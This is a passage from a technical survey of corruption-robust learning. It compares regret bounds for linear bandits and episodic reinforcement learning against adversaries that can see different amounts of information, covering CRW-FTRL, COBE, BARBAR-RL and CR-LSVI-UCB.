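The bonus adds little loss, for the same reason as in the K-armed case. With separate arms, B_t holds the largest 1/p so far for each arm. When an arm's probability falls from a previous low of q to p, its bonus grows by α(1/p − 1/q). The learner plays the arm with probability p, so this increase adds α(1 − p/q) to the loss, which is at most α ln(q/p). For linear rewards, the corresponding sum is at most αd plus α times the logarithm of the determinant of B_T, or about 3αd log T. Setting α to about C∞/√d balances this sum against the remaining damage, making both √d C∞ up to logarithms.

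The learner that uses these bonuses belongs to the family called follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), as do EXP3 and Tsallis-INF. In each round it picks the distribution over actions with the highest estimated total reward, including bonuses, minus a penalty that prevents it from committing too early. Here the penalty is the negative log-determinant of a matrix like G_t with one extra row and column. It grows without limit as the distribution stops covering some direction. The regret is of order

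d√T + √d C∞,

the same as for a parameter vector that never changes.

The method is circular because B_t depends on the learner's probabilities in round t, which depend on B_t. A solution to both conditions always exists, but it may be hard to compute. Liu and colleagues also give a version that avoids this problem by using B_{t−1}, but this raises the corruption term to dC∞, up to logarithmic factors.

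Against a weak adversary, it is sometimes better to ignore linearity. Consider a platform with 10,000 advertisements and 25 features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret over a million rounds is 25,000 + 5C∞ for the linear method and 100,000 + C∞ for EXP3.P, which ignores the features. The linear method is better until C∞ reaches about 18,750. Above that, EXP3.P is better, because the errors that corruption spreads from one advertisement to another outweigh the benefit of sharing information between them.

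### Ruling out the draws that a strong adversary waits for

A unit of corruption on the drawn action a can shift the estimate for b by as much as s_t(b) × s_t(a). The bonus matrix can handle s_t(b), but a strong adversary can wait for a draw with a large s_t(a), so a bound on the typical influence isn't enough.

Liu and colleagues prevent such draws. Their learner treats blends of actions as actions, and it plays a blend by drawing one of the original actions at random so that the average equals the blend. It chooses the blend from a continuous distribution with thin tails, and redraws if s_t(a) exceeds √d times a logarithmic factor. Because the tails are thin, rejecting draws barely changes the distribution.

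The corruption can now lower b's estimated total by at most about √d C S. The bonus reduces this to dC²/(4α) but adds αd. Setting α = C therefore gives a corruption term of order dC. This is optimal, because the lower bound of dC holds even when the parameter vector never changes.

But the bonus matrix and the thin-tailed sampling work together only if the sampling takes place in a space with about d² dimensions instead of d. The price of exploring that space raises the clean term, and the regret is of order

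√(d³T) + dC.

With 25 features and a million rounds, √(d³T) is 125,000, five times the usual d√T. The method also involves a circular condition, and Liu and colleagues think it is unlikely to run in polynomial time. Their polynomial-time alternative has regret of order d³√T + d^2.5 C. With 25 features, even without corruption, this falls below T only after about 244 million rounds. In 2024 they left open whether any learner could achieve d√T + dC.

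### Radii in place of inverse probabilities

Di and Gu answered yes in October 2026. Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL (corruption-robust radius-weighted FTRL), doesn't restrict which actions the learner may draw. It changes how much weight a draw gets in the estimates. Each action a has a radius r_t(a) of at least 1, and the learner estimates the reward of action b as k_t(b, a_t)y_t, where

k_t(b, a) = bᵀG_t⁻¹a/r_t(a) and G_t = Σ_a (p_t(a)/r_t(a)) a aᵀ.

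The radius appears in both formulas, so the estimate is still right on average when there is no corruption. The learner chooses the radii so that √(bᵀG_t⁻¹b) ≤ r_t(b) for every action b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|k_t(b, a)| ≤ r_t(b) × r_t(a)/r_t(a) = r_t(b).

The radius of the drawn action cancels, so a unit of corruption shifts the estimate for b by at most r_t(b), whichever action the learner drew. The bound therefore no longer depends on what the adversary waits for. CW-OFUL uses a related idea when it gives less weight to rewards from uncertain actions.

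The radii can still be large. With separate arms, the condition requires r_t(a) to be at least 1/p_t(a), and the estimate is the usual importance-weighted one. The radii help because they are predictable and never shrink, so the total damage to any action b is at most C times its final radius r_T(b). A bonus proportional to the radius can cancel this damage. For separate arms, this bound is C/q, which Yang and colleagues offset with their bonuses.

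Each round of CRW-FTRL goes as follows:

1. Choose the probabilities and the radii together. The probabilities maximize the estimated total reward, plus a bonus of α for each unit of radius, minus an entropy penalty like that of EXP3. The penalty for each action is multiplied by its radius, because the estimates for actions with large radii can jump further.
2. Draw an action and observe its reward.
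3. Estimate the reward of every action with k_t, adjusted so that corruption enters the learner's estimate of its own reward with weight 1. Add a small bonus for variance.
4. Add these estimates to the running totals.

The adjustment in step 3 raises the bound on the weight from r_t(b) to 3r_t(b), so α in the bonus must be at least 3C plus a term for random error. To keep the radii small, Di and Gu change coordinates and define r_t(a) as √(aᵀQ_t a), where the matrix Q_t can only grow. They choose Q_t with a log-determinant term, much as Liu and colleagues control their bonus matrix. The growth of the radii, weighted by the probabilities of the learner's actions, then adds up to order d log(dT) over the game. Multiplying this by α gives the corruption term dC.

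The method works with the K probabilities directly and never enters the space with d² dimensions, which is how it avoids the extra √d. With high probability, its regret is of order

√(dT log K) + dC,

up to logarithms. For an infinite action set, a fine grid like the one used with phased elimination gives d√T + dC. For a fixed set of actions, letting an adversary choose the clean rewards therefore doesn't increase the order of the worst-case regret, whether the corruption is weak or strong.

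The table gives the orders without logarithmic factors. The last column sets constants to 1 and uses a million rounds, a corruption budget of 1,000, and K = 10 for separate arms or d = 25 for linear rewards.

| Rewards | Adversary | Learner | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K arms | weak | EXP3.P | √(KT) + C∞ | 4,200 |
| K arms | strong | Yang and colleagues | √(KT) + KC | 13,200 |
| linear | weak | log-determinant FTRL, Liu and colleagues | d√T + √d C∞ | 30,000 |
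| linear | strong | continuous sampling, Liu and colleagues | √(d³T) + dC | 150,000 |
| linear | strong | CRW-FTRL, Di and Gu | d√T + dC | 50,000 |

### Limits of the new result

Di and Gu state their bound with explicit constants. For 25 features, 10,000 actions, a million rounds and a failure probability of 0.01, the bound on regret without corruption is about 3.2 million, more than the 2 million a learner could lose by always choosing the worst action. The bound falls below the worst possible regret only after roughly three million rounds. Each unit of corruption adds about 2,700 to the bound, compared with the 25 that the formula dC suggests. The actual regret may be far lower, but the paper has no experiments to test this.

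Computation is a larger obstacle. The learner keeps a probability for every action, and the grid for an infinite action set may need about 10^157 actions with 25 features and a million rounds. Even with a short list of actions, step 1 requires solving a difficult optimization problem in every round, and Di and Gu leave open how to do this efficiently with a guarantee. The 2024 question is therefore settled for the amount of regret but still open for practical algorithms on general action sets.

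The proof is also very new. Di and Gu report that two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed the core algorithm and the main proof strategy and worked out the detailed derivations. The human authors posed the problem, guided the work and audited the proofs.

CRW-FTRL and the strong-adversary methods of Yang and Liu must be given the corruption budget C. Yang and colleagues left open whether a learner needs the budget itself or only needs to know that an attacker exists. The earlier pair of games shows that it needs the budget, because the two games look the same to the learner even if it knows that an attacker may exist.

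Against a weak adversary, the learner does not need to know the corruption budget, even when the clean rewards are adversarial. Liu and colleagues note that later work extends the idea behind COBE to this setting. Applying this extension to their log-determinant method multiplies the regret bound by log T.

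## What can the adversary see in episodic reinforcement learning?

In every model so far, a round consists of a single choice, so an adversary can act only before it or after it. Reinforcement learning studies learners that make a series of choices, each of which affects the situation they face next. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the episodic version, the learner plays T episodes of H steps, and each step goes as follows:

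1. The learner observes the current state s, one of S possible states.
2. It chooses an action a, one of A possible actions.
3. It receives a reward whose distribution depends on s and a.
4. The environment draws the next state from probabilities that also depend on s and a. These are the transition probabilities.

A policy assigns an action to every state and step, and its value is the average total reward it earns in an episode. Regret is the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the learner used, summed over all episodes. A K-armed bandit is an MDP with one state, one step and K actions.

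*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) mentions self-driving cars misled by hacked navigation systems or altered traffic signs. In this example, the states are junctions, the actions are the roads out of them, and the reward depends on travel time. An adversary can corrupt the reward by delaying the car, or the transition by using a false sign to send the car to the wrong junction.

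### Corrupting where the learner goes

Corrupted transitions are harder to handle than corrupted rewards. If the transition probabilities never change, a learner can have regret of order √T even when an adversary chooses the rewards of every episode freely, much as EXP3.P does in a bandit. Wei and colleagues cite two results for the case where the adversary can also choose the transitions freely. A 2013 result shows that sublinear regret is then computationally hard, and a 2021 result shows that it is hard even with unlimited computing power. A budget on transition corruption is therefore essential.

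A corrupted transition also affects the rest of the episode. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* gives rewards and transitions separate budgets, C_r and C_p. When its learner estimates a policy's value from n trajectories, the error from corruption is at most (C_r + H C_p)/n. C_p is multiplied by H because one corrupted transition can make the learner lose the rewards of all the remaining steps.

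Wei and colleagues combine reward and transition corruption into one number. Suppose V assigns each next state a value between 0 and 1. The corruption of a state s and action a is the largest difference, over all choices of V, between the average of reward + V(next state) with the adversary and without it. If a false sign diverts the car to a dead end with probability 0.2 and a delay also lowers the reward by 0.1, the corruption is 0.3, because V can be 1 at the intended junction and 0 at the dead end.

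### Timing within an episode

The adversary can commit to its corruption before the episode, after the learner draws its policy, or during the episode after seeing each state and action.

Suppose the car's route planner sends it over a bridge with probability 0.99 and through a tunnel with probability 0.01, and the two routes differ in their first turn. Over 10,000 trips, an adversary wants every tunnel trip to earn a reward of 0 instead of 1. If it has to decide before the car leaves, it must block the tunnel on all 10,000 trips, which uses 10,000 units of corruption, although the car takes the tunnel only about 100 times. If it can wait for the first turn, it blocks the tunnel only on those trips and uses about 100 units. With only 100 units, an adversary that decides before the car leaves would spoil one tunnel trip on average.

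The car's first turn reveals the planner's draw, so the adversary doesn't need to see the draw itself. The learner that drew one arm for a whole block of rounds had the same weakness. If the two routes separated only at the fifth junction, the adversary couldn't infer the draw from watching the car until then.

If the planner draws each turn separately when the car reaches the junction, later turns stay secret, but the tunnel is still unprotected. The car can reach the tunnel entrance only by turning towards it, so an adversary that sees the state can infer the earlier action. An adversary that commits during the episode, before each action, is therefore stronger than one that must commit before the episode starts.

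Randomness in the environment can dilute corruption just as a random policy can. If traffic diversions send the car past a certain junction on one trip in a hundred, an adversary that commits before departure has to corrupt that junction on every trip, even if the planner is deterministic.

Knowing the policy and watching the episode give the adversary different information. An adversary that sees the full policy at the start knows how the learner will act in any state, but not which states the learner will reach by chance. If it only watches the episode unfold, it knows the learner's current state but not what the learner will do several steps later.

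### Learners that need the adversary to commit before the episode

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first sublinear regret bound for learners that see only their own trajectories while an adversary tampers with some transitions. Before each episode, the learner chooses a randomized policy. The adversary sees this policy and all past episodes, then decides whether to corrupt the episode. If it does, it can choose any rewards and transitions. The learner draws the policy it will follow only after the adversary has acted. The budget is the number of corrupted episodes, n, which the learner doesn't know.

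Their learner adapts the multi-layer race to MDPs, which creates two difficulties. The first is that successive elimination explores too slowly. If only one sequence of 20 left-or-right turns leads to the destination, a learner that has not ruled out any turn and chooses evenly between them gets there about once in a million episodes. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the regret of simple elimination can grow exponentially with H. Each of their layers therefore runs an optimistic planner called UCBVI, which estimates the rewards and transitions, adds a margin for uncertainty and follows the policy with the highest plausible value. The slower layers only restrict which actions the faster ones may consider.

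The other difficulty is that a slow layer can correct a fast one only if it has data from the same states. If a corrupted fast layer keeps visiting bad states that the slow layer never reaches, the error goes uncorrected. This can't happen in a bandit, which has only one state. The solution is to let slower layers take over in the middle of an episode. At each step, the learner switches from layer ℓ to a slower layer m with probability 2^−(m−ℓ)/(2mH), and it never switches back to a faster one. With H = 10, layer 5 takes over from layer 1 in about 0.6% of episodes and continues from the state layer 1 has reached.

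The episode's data go to the last layer in use, and layer ℓ receives an episode with probability below 2^−ℓ. If the adversary corrupts up to 1,024 episodes, layer 10 receives at most 12 of them with high probability (for δ = 0.01). This calculation requires the adversary to commit before the learner draws the schedule of layers. Each layer's policy is deterministic given the past data, so an adversary that could watch the episode would often recognize the layer from the learner's actions.

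Up to logarithms and powers of H, the regret is of order

n√(SAT) + S²An + SAn².

A second version replaces √(SAT) with a quantity that depends on the gaps between actions and grows only logarithmically with T. With 10 states, 5 actions, a million episodes and 100 corrupted ones, the version with √(SAT) comes to about 1.26 million, more than the 1 million the learner could lose if each episode is worth at most 1.

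BARBAR-RL, from *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, makes the corruption term additive. It treats every policy as an arm of BARBAR. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are 5^100 policies, too many to test separately, so the learner groups them by their estimated gaps and estimates all the policies in a group from the same episodes. To evaluate a policy, it strings together recorded outcomes of the state–action pairs that the policy would choose. The number of episodes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, which is about 161 here.

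In each episode, BARBAR-RL draws the group that will receive data, which dilutes the corruption as in BARBAR. The adversary must commit before it sees the learner's deterministic policy. The budgets C_r and C_p count the largest change over all states and actions at each step, so they are of the C∞ type, and the learner doesn't know them. In terms of T and the budgets, the regret is of order

√T + C_r + C_p + C_p(C_p + C_r),

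and 1/Δ can replace √T if it is smaller, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best policy and another one. The squared term comes from restarts. If corrupted transitions prevent the learner from completing its estimates in time, it discards the data and repeats that part of the epoch. An adversary can first mislead the learner without being detected and then force one restart after another, while the learner keeps relying on the misleading estimates.

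Wei and colleagues remove the square. Their adversary fixes the corruption of an episode using only earlier episodes, and its budget is C∞, with corruption measured as described above. COBE, the method that runs copies with different guesses at the budget, draws one copy per episode and follows its policy throughout. With a version of UCBVI as the base learner, the regret is of order

√(SAT) + S²A + SAC∞,

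again up to logarithms and powers of H. In the example with 10 states and a budget of 100, this is about 12,600.

COBE draws one copy to run for all H steps of an episode. If the copies differ in their first action, an adversary that watches the episode can aim its corruption at the copy with the right guess. The guarantee therefore requires the adversary to commit before the episode, not just before each action.

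### Learners for an adversary that watches

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* also covers a "cheated" adversary, which may choose its corruption after seeing the learner's policy, or even each state and action. Drawing policies at random no longer helps, so the learner again eliminates policies permanently, but only when the evidence against a policy would remain convincing after corruption of order √(HT). The regret is of order √T + C_r² + C_p², ignoring the dependence on S, A and H.

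The squared corruption terms in the bound act as a threshold. Below √T units of corruption, the learner keeps the best policy and its regret stays near the clean rate. Above √T, the squared terms exceed T, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. Giving SE-WR-Stop a fixed assumed budget works the same way.

Ye and colleagues let the adversary choose each step's corruption after seeing the state and the action. They count only the corruption of the state–action pairs the learner visited, which corresponds to C, but their main definition requires the budget to hold for every sequence of pairs. A footnote relaxes this to the sequence the learner visited, if regret is counted in the clean MDP. Their budget applies to each step of the episode separately, so the total over all H steps can be H times that budget.

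The table compares the protocols and gives the regret in terms of only T and the budget, omitting logarithmic factors. The regret for CR-LSVI-UCB, Ye and colleagues' learner, is for linear MDPs.

| Learner | When the adversary commits | What the budget counts | Learner knows the budget | Regret | What the learner draws at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered UCBVI | before the learner draws its policy | corrupted episodes, n | no | n√T + n² | the schedule of layers |
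| BARBAR-RL | before the learner draws its policy | largest change at each step, C_r and C_p | no | √T + C_r + C_p + C_p(C_p + C_r) | a group of policies |
| COBE with UCBVI | before the episode | largest change in each episode, C∞ | no | √T + C∞ | a copy of the base learner |
| Brute-force policy elimination | after the policy, or after each state and action | largest change at each step, C_r and C_p | no | √T + C_r² + C_p² | nothing that protects it |
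| CR-LSVI-UCB | after each state and action | change at visited pairs, C | yes | √T + C | nothing |

Counting corrupted episodes can overstate the damage. An adversary that alters each of a million episodes by 0.001 corrupts n = 1,000,000 episodes, but the total corruption is C∞ = 1,000.

### Uncertainty weighting with many states

Bounds that grow with the number of states S are of little use when there are millions of states. A linear MDP describes each state–action pair by d features, and the average rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in them. So for any function V, the average of reward + V(next state) is also linear in the features. A learner can then plan by running one linear regression for each step of the episode, starting with the last.

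CR-LSVI-UCB combines this with the uncertainty weights that CW-OFUL uses in linear bandits. Ye and colleagues define it for more general classes of functions, but in a linear MDP it works as follows:

1. Before each episode, set the value of every state after step H to zero.
2. For step h, from H down to 1, give each past episode a target: the reward observed at step h plus the current estimate of the next state's value.
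3. Fit a linear function to these targets. An observation whose features had uncertainty u when the learner made it gets weight min(1, α/u).
4. Add a margin of β times the current uncertainty, cap the result at 1, and let the value of a state be that of its best action.
5. Play the episode by choosing the action with the highest estimated value in each state.

A corrupted transition now does no more harm than a corrupted reward. It changes the next state and therefore the target in step 2, but estimated values lie between 0 and 1, so the average target moves by at most the corruption of that state–action pair. The measure takes the largest difference over all V because nobody knows in advance which values the learner will estimate.

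As in linear bandits, the weights limit the effect of each unit of corruption to about α, no matter which state and action the adversary waits for. The total error is therefore at most of order αC.

The constants differ from the bandit case. The learner computes the next state's values from the same past episodes that it uses in the regression, so the usual argument for independent noise fails. The margin has to cover every value function that the learner might have computed. Describing this family takes about d² numbers, and β grows from order √d to order d. Ye and colleagues choose α of order d/C, which keeps the corruption error at order d as well. The uncertainties in the down-weighted rounds add up to at most order d/α = C, as in the analysis of CW-OFUL. Multiplying by β gives dC for each step, and the total regret is of order

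H√(d³T) + HdC.

With 10 features, 10 steps, a million episodes and a corruption budget of 1,000, the bound for CR-LSVI-UCB is 316,000 + 100,000. In the same setting, the best additive bound of Wei and colleagues is of order Hd^4.5 √T + Hd⁴C∞, and its clean term alone is 316 million. Their learner is also computationally inefficient, while CR-LSVI-UCB is efficient whenever its weighted regressions are.

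The weights matter even if only a few episodes are corrupted. Wei and colleagues show that a straightforward extension of the unweighted method can have regret of order √(CT) when the adversary corrupts C of T episodes. If 100 episodes in a million are corrupted, √(CT) is 10,000, while a term linear in C is 100.

If the learner doesn't know the budget, it can assume a budget of √T, and the same cutoff applies as for CW-OFUL. If the adversary must commit before each episode, using CR-LSVI-UCB as the base learner of COBE gives a regret bound of H√(d³T) + HdC∞, even when the learner doesn't know the budget.

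Ye and colleagues extend the analysis beyond linear functions by replacing d with the eluder dimension, which measures how many observations can surprise the learner because earlier ones did not pin down their values. Their bound was the first for MDPs with general function classes in which the corruption is added to √T instead of multiplying it. The proof is harder than in the linear case because a linear function divided by a weight is still linear, while a general class may not contain the rescaled function. Ye and colleagues therefore group observations with similar weights, so that the weights roughly cancel within each group.

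### Errors that depend on the policy

The guarantee against a strong adversary is also useful when there is no adversary. Liu and colleagues study MDPs that are only approximately linear, where the linear model is more accurate for good policies than for bad ones. They assume that the model's average error over an episode is at most ρ times the regret of that episode's policy. One can treat the model errors as corruption of a truly linear MDP.

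The total corruption is then at most about ρ times the learner's regret, and the regret bound in turn depends on the corruption. Suppose the learner assumes a corruption budget of √(dT), which makes HdC equal to the clean term H√(d³T). If ρ is below a small constant times 1/(dH), up to logarithms, the corruption can exceed this budget only after the regret has exceeded its bound. But the regret bound holds as long as the corruption is within the budget, so neither can be exceeded first. The regret is therefore of order H√(d³T), the same as if the model were exact.

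This works only if the budget is measured by C. C∞ counts the largest error over all states and actions in every episode, even if the learner never encounters that error. With ρ = 1/(dH), C∞ can reach T/(dH), which makes HdC∞ as large as T.

### Is there a proved gap between weak and strong adversaries?

If the learner doesn't know the budget, the separation proved for bandits also holds in MDPs, because COBE achieves √T + C∞ there as well. A learner with regret of order √T on clean data therefore cannot avoid the squares in the bound for the cheated adversary.

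Suppose the learner knows the budget and each episode has a single step, starting in one of S states that appear equally often. One can then derive a gap between adversaries that commit before the draw and those that commit after it. Against an adversary that commits before the draw, the learner runs a separate copy of EXP3.P in each state, and the corruption in a given episode affects only the copy for that episode's state. Adding up the regret of the copies gives order √(SAT) + C∞, so neither S nor A multiplies the corruption.

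A strong adversary can force regret of order SAC if the game is long enough. As in the earlier argument, two games look the same to the learner, here because the adversary disguises the best action of one state as an inferior one. The adversary can do this in any state and with any inferior action, so to be safe the learner must play each of the S(A − 1) inferior state-action pairs on the order of C times, even if nobody attacks.

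This argument doesn't extend to longer episodes. The upper bound depends on EXP3.P treating corrupted rewards as ordinary adversarial rewards, and it can't treat corrupted transitions the same way. For weak adversaries, regret of order C∞ is unavoidable and COBE achieves SAC∞, which leaves a gap of a factor of SA between the bounds.

The situation is similar in linear MDPs. The lower bound for linear bandits gives √d C∞ against a weak adversary, while the upper bound for CR-LSVI-UCB gives HdC∞. CR-LSVI-UCB is deterministic, so it can't reach √d C∞ even in linear bandits, which are linear MDPs with one step. A learner that reaches the lower rate would have to randomize and keep the adversary from inferring its later actions from its early ones. In 2024, Liu and colleagues named the separation between weak and strong adversaries in general decision making, which includes MDPs, as a direction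 for future work.
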